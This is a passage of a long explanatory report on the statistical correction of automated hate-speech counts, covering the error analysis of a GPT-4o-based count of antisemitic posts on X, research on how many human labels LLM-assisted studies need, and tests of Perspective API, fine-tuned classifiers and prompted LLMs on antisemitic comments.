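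Sampling error alone gives a margin of about ±16,000 at 95% confidence, assuming each group's sample is a simple random one. Over 90% of the variance comes from the 695 unflagged posts. If the researchers had drawn the 5,000 posts in proportion to the two groups' sizes, about 2,040 would have been unflagged and the margin would have been closer to ±11,000. Liu and colleagues recommend proportional sampling as the starting point for such estimates. In their main tests, which sorted items into ten bands by automatic score, the best fixed regression-type correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

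The flagged sample has equal numbers of posts from six categories of different sizes, so it is not a simple random sample. GPT-4o had its highest precision in the three largest categories, so the 5.8% error rate probably gives too much weight to the small, error-prone ones. CCDH and JCPA don't break the 248 false positives down by category, but the precision figures limit how many each category could contain. The corrected total would be about 765,000 if as many as possible were in the large categories, and about 794,000 if as many as possible were in the small ones. The simple estimate is therefore near the bottom of the range.

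January 2025 is also over-represented, with 1,033 of the 5,000 posts, because the researchers ran that month first to see whether the prompt was working. This matters only if GPT-4o did better or worse in January than in other months. If 20% of January's unflagged posts were antisemitic, compared with 29% in the rest of the year, giving January the weight of a normal month would raise the total by about 5,000. None of these adjustments brings the corrected total close to the headline count of 679,584, so the headline count is very probably too low for this collection, as long as the researchers' own labels are sound.

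### Posts with a large audience

CCDH and JCPA also report that the posts they counted had 193 million views. An error rate for the average post is a poor guide to the accuracy of that total, because a few posts account for many of the views, including one with 7.1 million.

The researchers therefore read every flagged post with more than 250,000 views. They removed 21 of the 127 (16.5%) as wrongly flagged, nearly three times the error rate among flagged posts in the random sample. The rate is uncertain with only 127 posts (the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 24%), but it is clearly higher. Removing the 21 posts barely changed the count of posts but cut at least 5.25 million views from the total.

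It is unclear why the model did worse on these posts. Posts that condemn or report on antisemitism may reach more people than most abuse does, as happened on Twitter in October 2022, and classifiers often mistake such posts for hate.

The result was very different for the ten accounts with the most likes on flagged posts. The researchers read 679 of their posts and removed 3, or 0.4%. This is a base-rate effect. If an account repeatedly posts antisemitic material, a flag on one of its posts is very likely to be correct. After the check, 675 posts from these accounts remained in the study. They made up about 0.1% of all the posts and received 32% of the likes. CNN reported the 32% as a share of the posts.

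So a high average precision doesn't justify a claim about views. Someone has to read each of the most-viewed posts, in this case 127. For the rest, it helps to favour posts with more views when sampling. Dobi and colleagues choose posts with a probability that rises with their views and with a risk score, then weight the results to correct for the uneven selection. When their figures jump unexpectedly, specialists read the posts that most affect the estimate before anyone accepts the change as real.

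CCDH and JCPA's check left two gaps. It gave no special review to flagged posts with, say, 100,000 views, although the error rate may well have been higher there too. It also only removed posts from the count, so an antisemitic post with a million views that GPT-4o had put in "Other" would have stayed uncounted. 63% of the posts had no view figures, because the researchers' data tool supplied them only for posts with likes, reposts or replies. The groups therefore treat 193 million views as an underestimate.

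### What a larger sample would not fix

The corrected total applies only to the 1,147,914 posts that the queries found. The queries missed some coded posts, such as those that used only "globalists" or "1488", so neither the model nor the checkers reviewed them. The researchers left out "Israel" and "Zionist" to avoid counting political criticism as hate, so they also missed any antisemitic posts that used only those words. Checking 50,000 posts by hand would have made the total for this collection more precise, but would not have measured antisemitism outside it.

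The corrected total is about 2,100 posts a day, compared with ISD's average of about 1,800 after the takeover. The difference doesn't show that antisemitism on X rose by a sixth, because the two studies used different search terms and classifiers. CCDH and JCPA also counted only posts that had stayed online for at least a month.

The collection included no images, video or audio. *X Acted on Just 12% of Top Antisemitic Conspiracy Posts, Study Finds* (Swindle, 2025) reports that the researchers expected an undercount because of technical limits like these. That undercount is in addition to the posts GPT-4o missed within the collection.

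The data tool supplied at most 280 characters of each post, so GPT-4o classified longer posts from partial text. It also had no access to the account's history. The researchers judged the posts from the same limited text, which made the test fair to the model. But if the missing part of a post would have changed its meaning, the model and both checkers could have made the same mistake, and their matching labels would have counted as agreement.

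Everything above also assumes that the researchers' labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) includes a formula for imperfect human checkers. For each group, it subtracts the checkers' false-positive rate from the share they found, then divides by the difference between their recall and that false-positive rate. By this formula, if the researchers missed nothing and were equally strict with flagged and unflagged posts, they would have had to call about 19% of the posts outside the six categories antisemitic for the headline to be right. That error rate would be high for two people who labelled the posts independently and then discussed them, but it is possible where people disagree about what antisemitism is. If the researchers also missed some coded posts, their false-positive rate would have to be even higher.

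CCDH and JCPA are campaigning organisations, and CCDH says it wants to raise the "economic and reputational costs" for platforms that spread hate. Its researchers chose the categories, wrote the prompt and supplied the reference labels. It would be useful for outsiders to relabel some of the posts as a further check, especially the unflagged ones, which account for most of the correction.

### X's response

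X did not respond to CNN's request for comment on the study. It had sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on hate speech, and a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that appeal judges appeared sceptical of X's attempt to revive claims against two nonprofits for scraping tweets.

Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, has since accepted a commitment from X to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content in Britain within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X did not make the commitment in response to this study. CCDH was one of the groups that had given Ofcom evidence. The targets cover how fast X reviews reports, but not how often its decisions are right.

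## Experiments on how many human labels research needs

The correction to CCDH and JCPA's count changed a single total. Researchers more often use a classifier's labels to make comparisons, for example between two groups of users or two periods. The classifier's errors can then create a false difference or hide a real one, which researchers call misclassification bias.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) demonstrated this bias in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, using 448,000 English comments from news sites. People had already labelled each comment for toxicity (roughly, rudeness or abuse) and for whether it disclosed something about identity, such as race or ethnicity. The data also included each comment's number of likes. The researchers ran the comments through Google's Perspective tool and did each analysis twice, once with the human toxicity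 labels and once with Perspective's.

Perspective had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 score of 0.79, but it wrongly labelled comments toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Although this correlation was only 0.12, it changed the results of two analyses. In an analysis of factors associated with toxicity, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic with Perspective's labels, but not with the human labels. In an analysis of which comments disclose identity, the human labels showed a direct link with likes that did not appear with Perspective's labels.

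An invented example shows how a classifier can create a false difference. A researcher compares 10,000 comments that mention the writer's ethnicity with 10,000 that don't, and 10% of each set is toxic. The classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments in both sets, but it wrongly flags 6% of the harmless comments that mention ethnicity and only 2% of those that don't. It therefore flags 1,340 comments that mention ethnicity and 980 that don't. Its accuracy is 94%, but a researcher who trusts it will report that comments mentioning ethnicity are 37% more likely to be toxic. Collecting more comments would only make this false result look more certain.

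If the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both sets, it shrinks a real difference instead. With a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, it measures 78% of the true gap. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that errors can be relied on to cause underestimates only in simple linear regressions with one explanatory variable, and only if the errors are unrelated to that variable. Many researchers assume that errors always have this effect.

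They also reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, 19% stated that the classifier mislabelled some texts, and one corrected for the errors. Reporting accuracy does not replace a correction, because a figure of 92% does not show which comments the classifier mislabelled.

### The same hypotheses with human and LLM labels

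In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often an LLM's labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published data sets, three of them about hate speech, and drew up 2,361 hypotheses of the kind social scientists test. One was that the manifestos of Britain's Conservative Party contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour's. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the reference labels and with an LLM's labels, then compared which differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. They used 18 models and at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

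The table shows some of the results. A false finding is a significant difference that the reference labels do not support. The other two columns show real differences that the LLM's labels missed or reversed.

| Source of labels | False findings | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27% | 32% | 4% | 32% |
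| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so 31% is not the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that GPT-4o got wrong. As the last row shows, randomly assigned labels almost never revealed a real difference, but they also seldom produced a false one. GPT-4o's labels produced false findings three times as often as random labels did, so its errors tended to fall unevenly across the groups being compared.

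High accuracy gave limited protection. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score of 0.96 had a risk of 16%, and on another, a combination with an F1 of 0.93 had a risk of 50%. Tasks on which human annotators agreed closely had no lower risk. Results near the threshold for significance were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%, but clear results were sometimes wrong too.

Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which left the models with easier material than researchers usually have and probably lowered the 31%. But some data sets had only a few hundred texts, which probably raised it, because a handful of changed labels can then move a borderline result across the 5% significance threshold without changing the estimated difference much.

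All 18 models belong to the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, and much stronger models have appeared since. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with these newer models and published the results, so the 31% risk may not apply to current models. Better models should make fewer errors, but the remaining errors can still be unevenly distributed. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even frontier models disagree when they label data, and that the choice of model can therefore change the size and direction of the bias.

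That choice can also let researchers find the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to the next model released, because nobody has yet been able to tune a prompt on it.

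#### What 100 and 1,000 human labels changed

Baumann and colleagues then used some human labels in the analysis. With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no LLM labels, the rate of false findings was about 10%. When they kept the LLM's labels and replaced only 100 of them with human ones, the rate stayed between 30% and 38%, because thousands of labels remained uncorrected.

With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used an LLM. The comparison somewhat favours human labels, because the sample came from the same labels that served as the reference. On a task with 1,599 texts, 1,000 human labels are 63% of the reference set. In a study of millions of posts, 1,000 labels would cover a tiny part of the data and miss many differences that the full set would show. Baumann and colleagues found that adding labels from a strong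 LLM can lower the overall risk when researchers can collect only a few dozen human labels.

### Correcting the machine with a random sample

Several statistical methods use both kinds of label without treating the machine's as correct. In prediction-powered inference, the machine labels everything, people label a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the machine is on average. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average, such as the share of hateful posts:

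estimate = (mean machine label over all posts) + (mean of human label minus machine label over the checked posts)

A label is 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless. On the invented platform with 1,000,000 posts, the classifier flags 2.88% of posts, but only 1% are hateful. In a typical random sample of 10,000 posts, the classifier flags 288 and annotators find 100 hateful ones. The annotators' labels therefore average 1.88 percentage points lower than the classifier's, and subtracting this gap from 2.88% gives the correct 1%.

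The formula removes the bias, but in this example its margin of error is about ±0.28 points, wider than the ±0.20 from using only the 10,000 human labels. The classifier makes so many false alarms that correcting for them adds more noise than its labels remove. A tuned version of the method multiplies the classifier's labels by a weight, here about 0.31, and reduces the margin to ±0.17. For a simple total like this, the tuned version does much the same as the weighting by group that corrected the count on X.

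*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule for how many human labels a classifier can save. When unlabelled posts far outnumber labelled ones, the number of human labels needed falls by a share equal to the squared correlation between machine and human labels. For the invented classifier, which has 90% recall and 97.9% accuracy, that share is 27%. It would be 72% if 10% of posts were hateful instead of 1%. A classifier therefore saves less human work when hate is rare. Using its probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels can help, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that this choice materially affects how efficiently human and machine labels combine.

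The method has two conditions that are easy to break. The checked posts must be a random sample of the posts under study, and the researchers must not use the same human labels to train the classifier or adjust its prompt, since it will then appear more accurate on those posts than on the rest. Song and colleagues show that this reuse, known as double-dipping, makes confidence intervals too narrow. CCDH and JCPA avoided it by drawing a new sample after settling on a prompt.

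#### Known chances of selection

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the idea to samples in which some posts are more likely to be checked than others. It gives every post a corrected label, which researchers can then use in a regression. In the simplest form, unchecked posts keep the machine's label, and checked posts get:

corrected label = machine label + (human label − machine label) ÷ π

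Here π is the probability that the post would enter the sample. Suppose it is 0.1 and the machine has missed ten similar hateful posts. On average, annotators check one of them. Its corrected label is 0 + 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, while the other nine keep their 0. The ten labels add up to 10, the correct number of hateful posts, although a label of 10 makes no sense for a single post. If the machine has instead wrongly flagged ten similar posts as hateful, the checked post gets 1 − 1 ÷ 0.1, or −9, and the other nine keep their 1, so the labels add up to 0.

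This works only if researchers know π for every post and it is never zero. If researchers choose posts because they look odd, they can't tell how many unchecked posts each one represents. If a type of post cannot be selected, the classifier's errors on it stay in the data. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, therefore advise recording the selection probabilities along with the labels.

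Correcting for errors in LLM labels makes researchers miss more real differences. Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference. With as few as 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced false findings to the 5% that the significance test is meant to allow. But the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and LLM labels. Simple mixing treats thousands of machine labels as correct, so it finds many differences, both real and false. A corrected analysis has wider confidence intervals because its evidence comes largely from the human labels.

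In theory, a well-tuned correction should be at least as precise as human labels alone when samples are large. Baumann and colleagues found that human labels alone were better on average, probably because small samples made the tuning uncertain. TeBlunthuis and colleagues, who are more optimistic, built a method that models how the classifier's errors depend on the other variables. In their simulations, correction made even biased and fairly inaccurate classifiers useful.

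### When the human labels are wrong

These corrections adjust the machine's labels towards the human ones, so they also bring in the annotators' mistakes. Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 items, of which two annotators labelled a random 10%. Some items were hard for everyone, so the annotators often made the same mistake. The researchers tried to estimate the strength of the relation between the label and another variable, which was truly 1. Standard design-based correction with the annotators' majority label failed, as did using one annotator or the machine alone. The average estimates were between 0.15 and 0.59, and the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value.

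A majority vote removes errors that annotators make independently, but not errors they share, such as missing a code that none of them knows.

Chew and Williams solve this by having an expert label a random sample of the checked items, again with known probabilities. They use the expert's labels to adjust the annotators' labels, then use the adjusted labels to correct the machine's. In the simulations this removed the bias. It also had 10% to 17% less error than using the expert's labels alone, except when the annotators were so unreliable that their labels added nothing. On about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, using the majority label understated the relation between being logged in and making personal attacks by almost a quarter, while the two-step correction came within 1% of the target. The target was the judgement of a separate panel of crowdworkers, so the test shows that the method can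 recover a chosen standard, whether or not that standard is right.

The researchers suggest that, in projects like those they studied, annotators check 10% to 20% of the items and an expert decides 10% to 25% of those. The expert should see more of the items on which annotators disagree, but also some on which they agree, to catch mistakes the annotators share.

If no expert is available, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) offers a correction that uses three or more imperfect labels per item, from people or models. However, different LLMs often make the same mistakes, so labels from three LLMs may add much less information than three independent labels.

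### Random checks and triage

In random checks, reviewers spend most of their effort on posts that the machine labelled correctly, which triage is meant to avoid. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) used both methods on the same data in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, so the two can be compared.

Researchers studied 124,757 conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. A small LLM, Ministral, labelled each conversation as toxic or not and scored it from 0 to 10 on eight features, such as escalation and subtle criticism. A second program, trained on 898 conversations that people had labelled, used the eight scores to predict where Ministral was wrong. It flagged 1,874 conversations, or 1.5%. Two of the researchers read these in about 16 person-hours, roughly half a minute per conversation, and changed 169 labels, 155 of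 them from harmless to toxic. The changes raised the number of toxic conversations from 805 to 946.

The trained program caught 69% of Ministral's errors on the 898 test conversations, and simpler forms of triage caught far fewer. Reviewing the conversations on which Ministral reported low confidence caught 14%, and reviewing those on which a second LLM disagreed caught 5%.

Nobody could have worked out the number of errors in the whole data set from the flagged conversations alone. Applying their 9% error rate to all 124,757 conversations would give about 11,000 errors, which is far too high because the program had picked out the doubtful cases. Counting only the errors among the flagged conversations would give 169, which is a minimum because it assumes there were none elsewhere.

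To estimate how many errors triage had missed, the researchers checked a random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations, 4,800 labelled harmless and 200 labelled toxic. They found 4 errors among those labelled harmless and 7 among those labelled toxic. Scaled up to all the unflagged conversations, this means about 129 more errors, so triage had found a little over half of the total. Roughly 100 of the 129 would be toxic conversations that Ministral missed. The estimate of 100 is based on 4 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 28 to 260.

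Readers found one error for every 11 conversations they read in triage, and one for every 455 in the random check. Triage is the better use of a reader's time for cleaning a data set, but only the random check could show how many errors were left.

A compromise is to favour doubtful posts while giving every post some chance of selection. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind that weights each human label by its known probability of selection. On a data set of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best rival method. A random sample of fixed size needs only about 385 for that width at 95% confidence. The new method needs more because it lets researchers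 look at the results at any time and stop as soon as they are precise enough.

### Labels for training a classifier

Labels too inaccurate for counting comments can still be good enough for training a classifier. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German parties and used an LLM to pick out 25,974 about immigration. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these for hostility towards immigrants. The team kept 1,200 of the labelled comments for tuning and testing and used the other 3,800 for training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool. The researchers then trained four small classifiers on each set of labels.

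The 3,800 human labels cost $316, while GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool cost about $28. Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels. The best of them reached an F1 score, averaged over hostile and other comments, of 0.77, compared with 0.73 after training on human labels. The fourth classifier scored 0.74 with human labels and 0.72 with GPT-5.2 labels.

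Yet the crowdworkers had confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 called hostile. Some of the disagreement must be due to the crowdworkers, since most of their labels came from one person per comment. Even so, a direct count of GPT-5.2's labels could badly overstate hostility. The errors also varied by topic, so using its labels to compare topics would be misleading. The share of border control comments it called hostile was 49 percentage points higher than the share people did, while on rejection rhetoric it matched them exactly. Training on seven times as many labels can make up for many individual errors, but more labels don't remove systematic errors from a count or a comparison.

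Hakimi and colleagues also tested active learning, which repeatedly selects the comments whose labels are likely to improve the classifier most, has them labelled and retrains the classifier. None of the four selection methods reliably beat random selection, whether the labels came from people or from an LLM. The most consistent method raised F1 by up to 0.03 on some classifiers but lowered it by as much on another. Any advantage over random selection might be larger in an unfiltered collection, where most comments have nothing to do with immigration.

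Classifiers trained on LLM labels were more confident when they were wrong than those trained on human labels. After training on GPT-5.2's labels, 11% to 30% of errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% after training on human labels. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to moderators would therefore miss a larger share of the errors if its classifier was trained on LLM labels.

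### A test set with three hateful posts

The TikTok comparison was possible only because people had labelled a test set with enough hostile comments in it. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, Huang (2026) studied how hateful posts spread on Bluesky and used GPT-4o to help find them. GPT-4o's accuracy was 97.7% on 133 posts labelled by hand, but only three of those posts were hateful, and it found one of them. A program that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy.

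Huang reports the recall of one in three along with the accuracy and treats manual inspection as a necessary part of the method. GPT-4o missed two of the three hateful posts whose spread the study set out to analyse. With only three such posts, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 6% to 79% (Wilson method), so the test showed little except that GPT-4o can miss important cases.

Measuring recall to within ten percentage points can take about 96 hateful posts. At the base rate of 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, finding that many would take a random sample of about 33,000 posts. Researchers can read far fewer if they sample posts with high classifier scores more heavily, then weight the results to correct for the known sampling probabilities.

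### When a manual sample is indispensable

Before paying for labels, a researcher can calculate how much the classifier's error rates would have to change to produce the finding on their own. Suppose 1% of posts on a platform are hateful, and a classifier with 90% recall flags 3% of posts one month and 4% the next. A rise in its false-alarm rate from about 2% to 3% would explain the whole increase, and a burst of counter-speech could easily cause that. The researcher therefore needs to check a sample of flagged posts from each month by hand, and a sample of unflagged posts from each month too if recall may have changed.

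If the flagged share had risen from 3% to 30%, false alarms alone could explain the rise only if the classifier had begun to flag almost 30% of harmless posts. GPT-5.2's results on border control show that errors this large do occur, so the possibility is worth checking. If the rise were false, only about one in 33 flagged posts would be hateful, so reading 30 flagged posts would normally be enough to tell whether it was real.

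The number of posts people label matters more than the share of the collection they label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts. For a million posts, that means at least 50,000 labels, far more than most comparisons need. For 2,000 posts, it means 100 to 200 labels, which may be too few.

Checking a sample by hand adds little when nobody will draw a conclusion from the classifier's error rate. If a person reads every flagged post before acting on it, and no one makes claims about the unflagged posts, a separate sample of flagged posts would mostly repeat that work. Checking a random sample of training labels is also of limited use if researchers will test the finished classifier on a separate human-labelled set. If the machine's labels correlate only weakly with the human ones, researchers can report the human sample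 alone.

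## Tests of automated tools on antisemitic comments

Researchers have tested three generations of tools on antisemitic comments: general toxicity scorers, classifiers trained on labelled examples of antisemitism, and LLMs that follow written instructions. These tests show the kinds of post each tool gets wrong, a detail missing from an overall accuracy figure.

### What Perspective scores

The best-known toxicity scorer is Perspective API, which several of the studies above used. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered it free since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective gives a text a score between 0 and 1 on each of six attributes. "Toxicity" covers rude or unreasonable remarks that tend to drive people out of a discussion. "Identity attack" means a negative or hateful comment about someone because of their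 identity. Each score estimates how likely a reader is to think the text has that attribute. The program has no information about the author or the conversation.

Antisemitic comments should count as toxic, but Perspective was trained on labels from crowdworkers, who may not recognise coded antisemitism. In *How toxic is antisemitism?*, Mihaljević and Steffen (2022) found a comment in Jigsaw's published data about "occultist blood suckers" and Zionists who wanted a world war. Fifty-four crowdworkers had given it an average toxicity of only 0.33.

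### Scores for German posts

Mihaljević and Steffen ran 3,642 German posts from the Covid-19 pandemic through Perspective. About 3,200 came from Telegram and the rest from Twitter. Their research team had labelled 679 as antisemitic, a label that included posts criticising antisemitism. The team distinguished three forms. Explicit antisemitism names Jews or Israel. Encoded antisemitism uses the old stereotypes without naming Jews or Israel, for example by blaming the pandemic on a secret financial elite. Post-Holocaust antisemitism exploits the victims of the Holocaust for a political argument, as when opponents of vaccination compared themselves to Jews under the Nazis.

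Perspective's median identity attack score was 0.83 for explicit posts, 0.63 for post-Holocaust posts and 0.53 for encoded ones, compared with 0.33 for posts not labelled antisemitic. All three kinds of antisemitic post scored higher than the rest, but the highest scores went to the explicit ones, which a word search would also have found. With a toxicity threshold of 0.5, Perspective would have missed about a third of the explicit posts and more than half of the other two kinds.

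Posts that criticised antisemitism had higher median scores than posts that endorsed it on every attribute except threat. Some of the gap may reflect differences between platforms, because nearly all the critical posts came from Twitter and most of the endorsing ones from Telegram. Comparing two single sentences avoids this problem. "The Holocaust did not happen" scored 0.07 for identity attack, while a sentence calling the Holocaust unique in its contempt for humanity scored 0.93.

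Mihaljević and Steffen then changed the posts to see what affected the scores. Adding "#Juden" ("#Jews") to the end of all 679 posts raised the identity attack score by 0.20 on average, and the share of posts scoring above 0.5 rose from 72% to 96%. Adding "#Israel" raised the score by 0.13 on average. The scores of short posts changed most, some by as much as 0.7, while those of posts over 2,000 characters hardly changed. This may be because Perspective, according to Hartmann and colleagues, scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation does not mention.

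For the opposite test, Mihaljević and Steffen took 89 explicit posts that endorsed antisemitism and replaced the words for Jews with codes. Perspective gave 69 of the original posts a toxicity score above 0.5. The number fell to 59 with "Zionist" and 49 with "globalist", but rose to 76 with "Satanist Freemason", probably because "satanist" itself sounds abusive. This test may understate how well codes disguise antisemitism, since the posts still contained all their other insults and threats. Mihaljević and Steffen recommend continuous manual sample checks wherever people use Perspective for moderation, and training the people who do the checks to recognise the codes.

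### Comments gathered without keywords

Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević (2024), in *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?*, repeated the test on a much larger collection of about 3,500 antisemitic comments and 53,500 others. The comments came from the project Decoding Antisemitism, which had labelled comments in English, French and German from news sites and social media. The project chose discussions likely to provoke antisemitism and did not filter the comments by keyword, so many of the antisemitic ones were allusions, puns or irony.

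Three quarters of the antisemitic comments had a toxicity score below 0.5. Identity attack scores were higher, but about 70% of them were below 0.7, Perspective's recommended threshold at the time. The table gives the median identity attack scores for comments with and without a word for Jews or Israel.

| Human label | No such word | At least one such word |
|---|---|---|
| Not antisemitic | 0.15 | 0.59 |
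| Antisemitic | 0.49 | 0.64 |

A typical harmless comment that mentioned Jews or Israel thus scored higher than a typical antisemitic comment that didn't. Among comments that did mention them, the median scores for harmless and antisemitic ones were close, so the score was little help in telling them apart. One comment arguing that the vast majority of Muslims want to live in peace scored 0.71, apparently because its first sentence named the stereotype it was rejecting.

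The choice of threshold can make a tool's results much worse. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective on 1,592 German newspaper comments, 329 of which contained hate speech of various kinds. At a threshold of 0.8, which many studies have used, Perspective caught 6 of the 329. At 0.38 it caught 47%, but more than half of its flags were wrong.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but will remain active only until 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February and offers no help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen.

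Nobody will be able to repeat these tests after that date. The results may already be outdated, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored one collection of texts with a later version and found 49% fewer labelled toxic. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts to preserve a partial record.

### Classifiers trained on antisemitism

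Steffen and colleagues also trained their own classifiers on about 23,000 of the English comments, a tenth of which were antisemitic. They did this by fine-tuning, or further training, two existing language models: an open model from the BERT family, which dates from 2018, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5.

On comments held back for testing, the BERT model had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.65, for an F1 score of 0.70. GPT-3.5 had almost the same precision but a recall of 0.79, for an F1 of 0.77.

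Both models did worse on unfamiliar material. The BERT model's F1 fell to 0.60 on comments about two events that were not in the training data, the 2022 World Cup and Kanye West's antisemitic remarks, while GPT-3.5 stayed at 0.76. On 6,941 tweets that Jikeli's team had labelled, BERT scored 0.53 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.70. Jikeli's annotators could look at threads, images and links, which neither model received. Steffen and colleagues had excluded from their own data every comment that was antisemitic only in context.

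#### ISD's change of plan on YouTube

ISD and CASM studied YouTube before they studied Twitter. In *Using a German-language classifier to detect antisemitism on YouTube*, Gatewood, Ring and Smirnova (2021) describe training a series of classifiers on 46,215 comments. The comments came from 1,753 videos that earlier ISD research had linked to antisemitism, so that the training data would contain enough antisemitic comments.

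After a keyword filter, the first classifier sorted comments by whether they concerned Judaism, Jews or Israel. It was 92% accurate once analysts had coded a little over 600 comments. Analysts then read a random sample of the comments it had marked relevant and confirmed the figure. The sample included none of the comments the classifier had rejected, so the check could not show how many relevant ones it had missed.

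The team had planned to sort the relevant comments directly into antisemitic and not antisemitic. When the analysts began coding, they found a great deal of discussion about antisemitism, including comments that called someone an antisemite for denying Israel's right to exist. The algorithm had trouble telling such accusations from antisemitic statements, because both contain the same claim about Israel. The team therefore used one classifier to pick out everything related to antisemitism, including comments that condemned it, and another to search those results for antisemitic comments.

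The first of these was about 80% accurate and selected 745 comments. The second, also 80% accurate, labelled 530 of them antisemitic. If that accuracy held for all 745, about 149 labels were wrong, and the true number of antisemitic comments among them could be anywhere from 381 to 679. Splitting the task also means that antisemitic comments can be missed at more stages. If each of the three classifiers had a recall of 90%, only 73% of the antisemitic comments would pass all three, not counting any lost to the keyword filters.

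ISD writes that manual vetting matters most for comments whose language and context are hardest to interpret. The clearest difficulty in this project was distinguishing comments that state an antisemitic view from those that attribute it to someone else. Gatewood and colleagues also list irony, words with several meanings, spelling variations and coded language as difficulties. They consider the classifier good enough for finding videos that attract many antisemitic comments, because that doesn't require catching every one.

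### LLMs with written instructions

An LLM can work from a description of antisemitism without training on thousands of labelled comments, so the wording of the prompt matters. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tried several prompts with eight open models on 11,315 tweets from Jikeli's team, 17% of them antisemitic. The best prompt took the model through five steps:

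1. Break down the post.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and its examples.
5. Judge the author's stance towards Jews.

In the main comparison, this prompt raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13 over only telling the model to think step by step. Steps 2, 3 and 5 helped most. They all concern what the author is doing with the words, which Perspective largely failed to detect. Most of the models did slightly better without step 4.

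Other tests also suggest that adding a definition doesn't reliably reduce a model's errors. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, had GPT-4o and a small Llama model classify reports of incidents, such as vandalism or threats, instead of posts. Definitions helped with incidents that centred on antisemitic rhetoric, while labelled examples helped more with physical acts. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found that a definition can also make a model miss more hateful statements. When they added one that didn't list immigrants as a protected group, the model Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before.

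Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had the best result in the test by Patel and colleagues, an F1 of 0.66. It scored 0.73 on the earlier version of the tweet collection, which had 6,941 tweets. The fine-tuned BERT and GPT-3.5 models had scored 0.53 and 0.70 on the same tweets, so this is fairly good evidence of progress.

#### An easier test

Blue Square Alliance's *Testing Next-Generation AI to Better Detect Antisemitism* (2025) reports much higher scores. The organisation, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2 on about 450 posts. It prompted the models with detailed rules for coded language and criticism of Israel, and told them to label truly ambiguous posts "Not Antisemitic". F1 for antisemitic posts ranged from 0.85 to 0.89, and recall from 0.83 to 0.88.

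Many of the posts required knowledge of tropes or coded terms, so the test was not trivial. But none was a reply, which excluded posts that make sense only as part of a thread, and none referred to obscure incidents or to events after the models' training. Blue Square Alliance itself says that the set does not represent real social media.

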